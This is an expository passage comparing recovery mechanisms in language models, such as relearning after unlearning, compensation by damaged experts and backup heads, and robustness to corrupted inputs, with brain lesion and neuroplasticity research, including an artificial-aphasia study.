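The speed of relearning can help show whether a removal was complete. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares two ways of removing knowledge from a model. The first, an ordinary method, suppresses the knowledge after training. The second confines the knowledge to chosen weights during the original training so that researchers can remove it. After the first method, the model needed only 50 steps of retraining to match a model that had learned the material normally, so it had probably kept much of the knowledge in some form. After the second, the model needed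 350 steps, as many as a model whose training data had been strictly filtered. However, this model was also slightly worse in general, which might have slowed its relearning.

Wang and colleagues came closer to imitating a brain lesion followed by therapy. They used OLMoE, a model whose layers each have 64 small networks called experts, eight of which process each token. They overwrote the weights of selected experts with random values, because damaged brain regions often stay active. They then froze the damaged experts and trained the others on everyday conversations or language exercises. This training partly restored the model's abilities.

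Unlike removed experts, the damaged experts still send signals, because their values are random rather than absent. The healthy experts therefore have to compensate for this interference as well as for the lost abilities. Partly damaged cortex may cause similar interference in mice.

Further training doesn't always lead other components to take over. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) trained GPT-2 Small on sentences that ended with the wrong name, until its name movers stopped copying the right one. After a little retraining on correct sentences, the original mechanisms returned. The name movers were still in the network, so restoring them may have been the easiest solution.

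In the same study, training on correct sentences from the start turned one backup head into a name mover, and its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8. Researchers could test whether the backups take over in this way by permanently removing the name movers and then training the model. They could then ablate the backups, as they silence a suspected substitute in a recovered monkey. They could also train one copy of the model on naming sentences and another on unrelated text, to separate the effect of practice at the task from general adjustment to the loss.

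### Is repairing a damaged input the same thing?

Language models can often answer correctly when the text itself is damaged. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers without MLPs to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. They used only intact sequences in training, then blanked out or replaced some of the numbers in testing. The larger model still gave the right answer half the time with 40% of the numbers corrupted.

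To trace the recovery, the researchers copied activity from a run on the intact sequence into a run on the corrupted one, one position at a time. In the first layer, copying at corrupted positions had about 20 times as much effect as copying at intact ones. By the fourth or fifth layer, copying at intact positions had more effect, and in the last layers nearly all the effect came from the position where the model makes its prediction. Five ordinary language models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, showed a similar shift.

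Garg and Beck call this problem related to self-repair but distinct from it, which seems right. Both rely on existing connections, and neither requires training on the damage. But a corrupted input gives the whole model less information, whereas an ablation keeps the information and removes a step that uses it. Similarly, a person can struggle to follow speech because the room is noisy or because a stroke has damaged their brain.

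The model may not restore the missing input. If the sequence is 2, 4, blank, 8, 10, the last two numbers are enough to predict 12. Garg and Beck found that when the model answered correctly, its internal state at the prediction position stayed close to its state on the intact sequence. But the two states would be close whether the model reconstructed the 6 or predicted 12 without it.

They also ablated up to all eight heads in a single layer, and accuracy stayed close to normal on average. They conclude that recovery doesn't depend on any particular group of heads within one layer. But averaging over layers could hide one layer that matters, and self-repair in later layers could hide the loss of heads that normally help. Ablating heads in several layers at once would better test whether the two abilities share the same parts.

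Training can improve this kind of recovery. After further training with half the numbers corrupted, the model tolerated 90% corruption before its accuracy fell to half, and it did almost as well as before on intact sequences. The improvement required changing the weights, so it is more like an animal's learning than self-repair.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Damage also produces different symptoms in brains and language models. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one component at a time, in five models with about a billion parameters each. They scored the models' writing and 6,000 samples from people with and without aphasia on the same list of symptoms. Some damaged models resembled some types of aphasia more than others, but the mix and total number of symptoms were very different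 from those in people with aphasia.

Roll and colleagues conclude that aphasia depends on how the human brain learns and processes language, and isn't a general result of damaging a language system. Timing may also contribute, because people who can take part in such recordings have usually had time to recover, while the models had none. Roll and colleagues treat their results as a stress test, not as a guide to what each component normally does.

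Connections between brain areas often run both ways. The two hemispheres can correct each other, and losing an area of cortex can kill the cells in the thalamus that sent it input. Within a single run, a transformer has no connections from later layers back to earlier ones, so for a given text an ablation can't affect the layers before it, and those layers can't help repair the damage.

An experiment on a model can also be repeated exactly, unlike one on an animal. Roll and colleagues made their model always choose the most probable token, so the same prompt always gave the same answer. Researchers can run a model on the same sentence with and without a part, then restore the part perfectly. A fixed model also carries nothing over from one run to the next, whereas the monkeys that lost the use of LIP carried what they had learned into the next session.

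Finally, researchers can read every number inside a model and hold any one constant, as Gong and colleagues did with the backup heads. This avoids the difficulty Mace identifies in brain circuits. A comparable experiment in a finch would have to keep every neuron in HVC firing in its normal pattern while Nif was silent.
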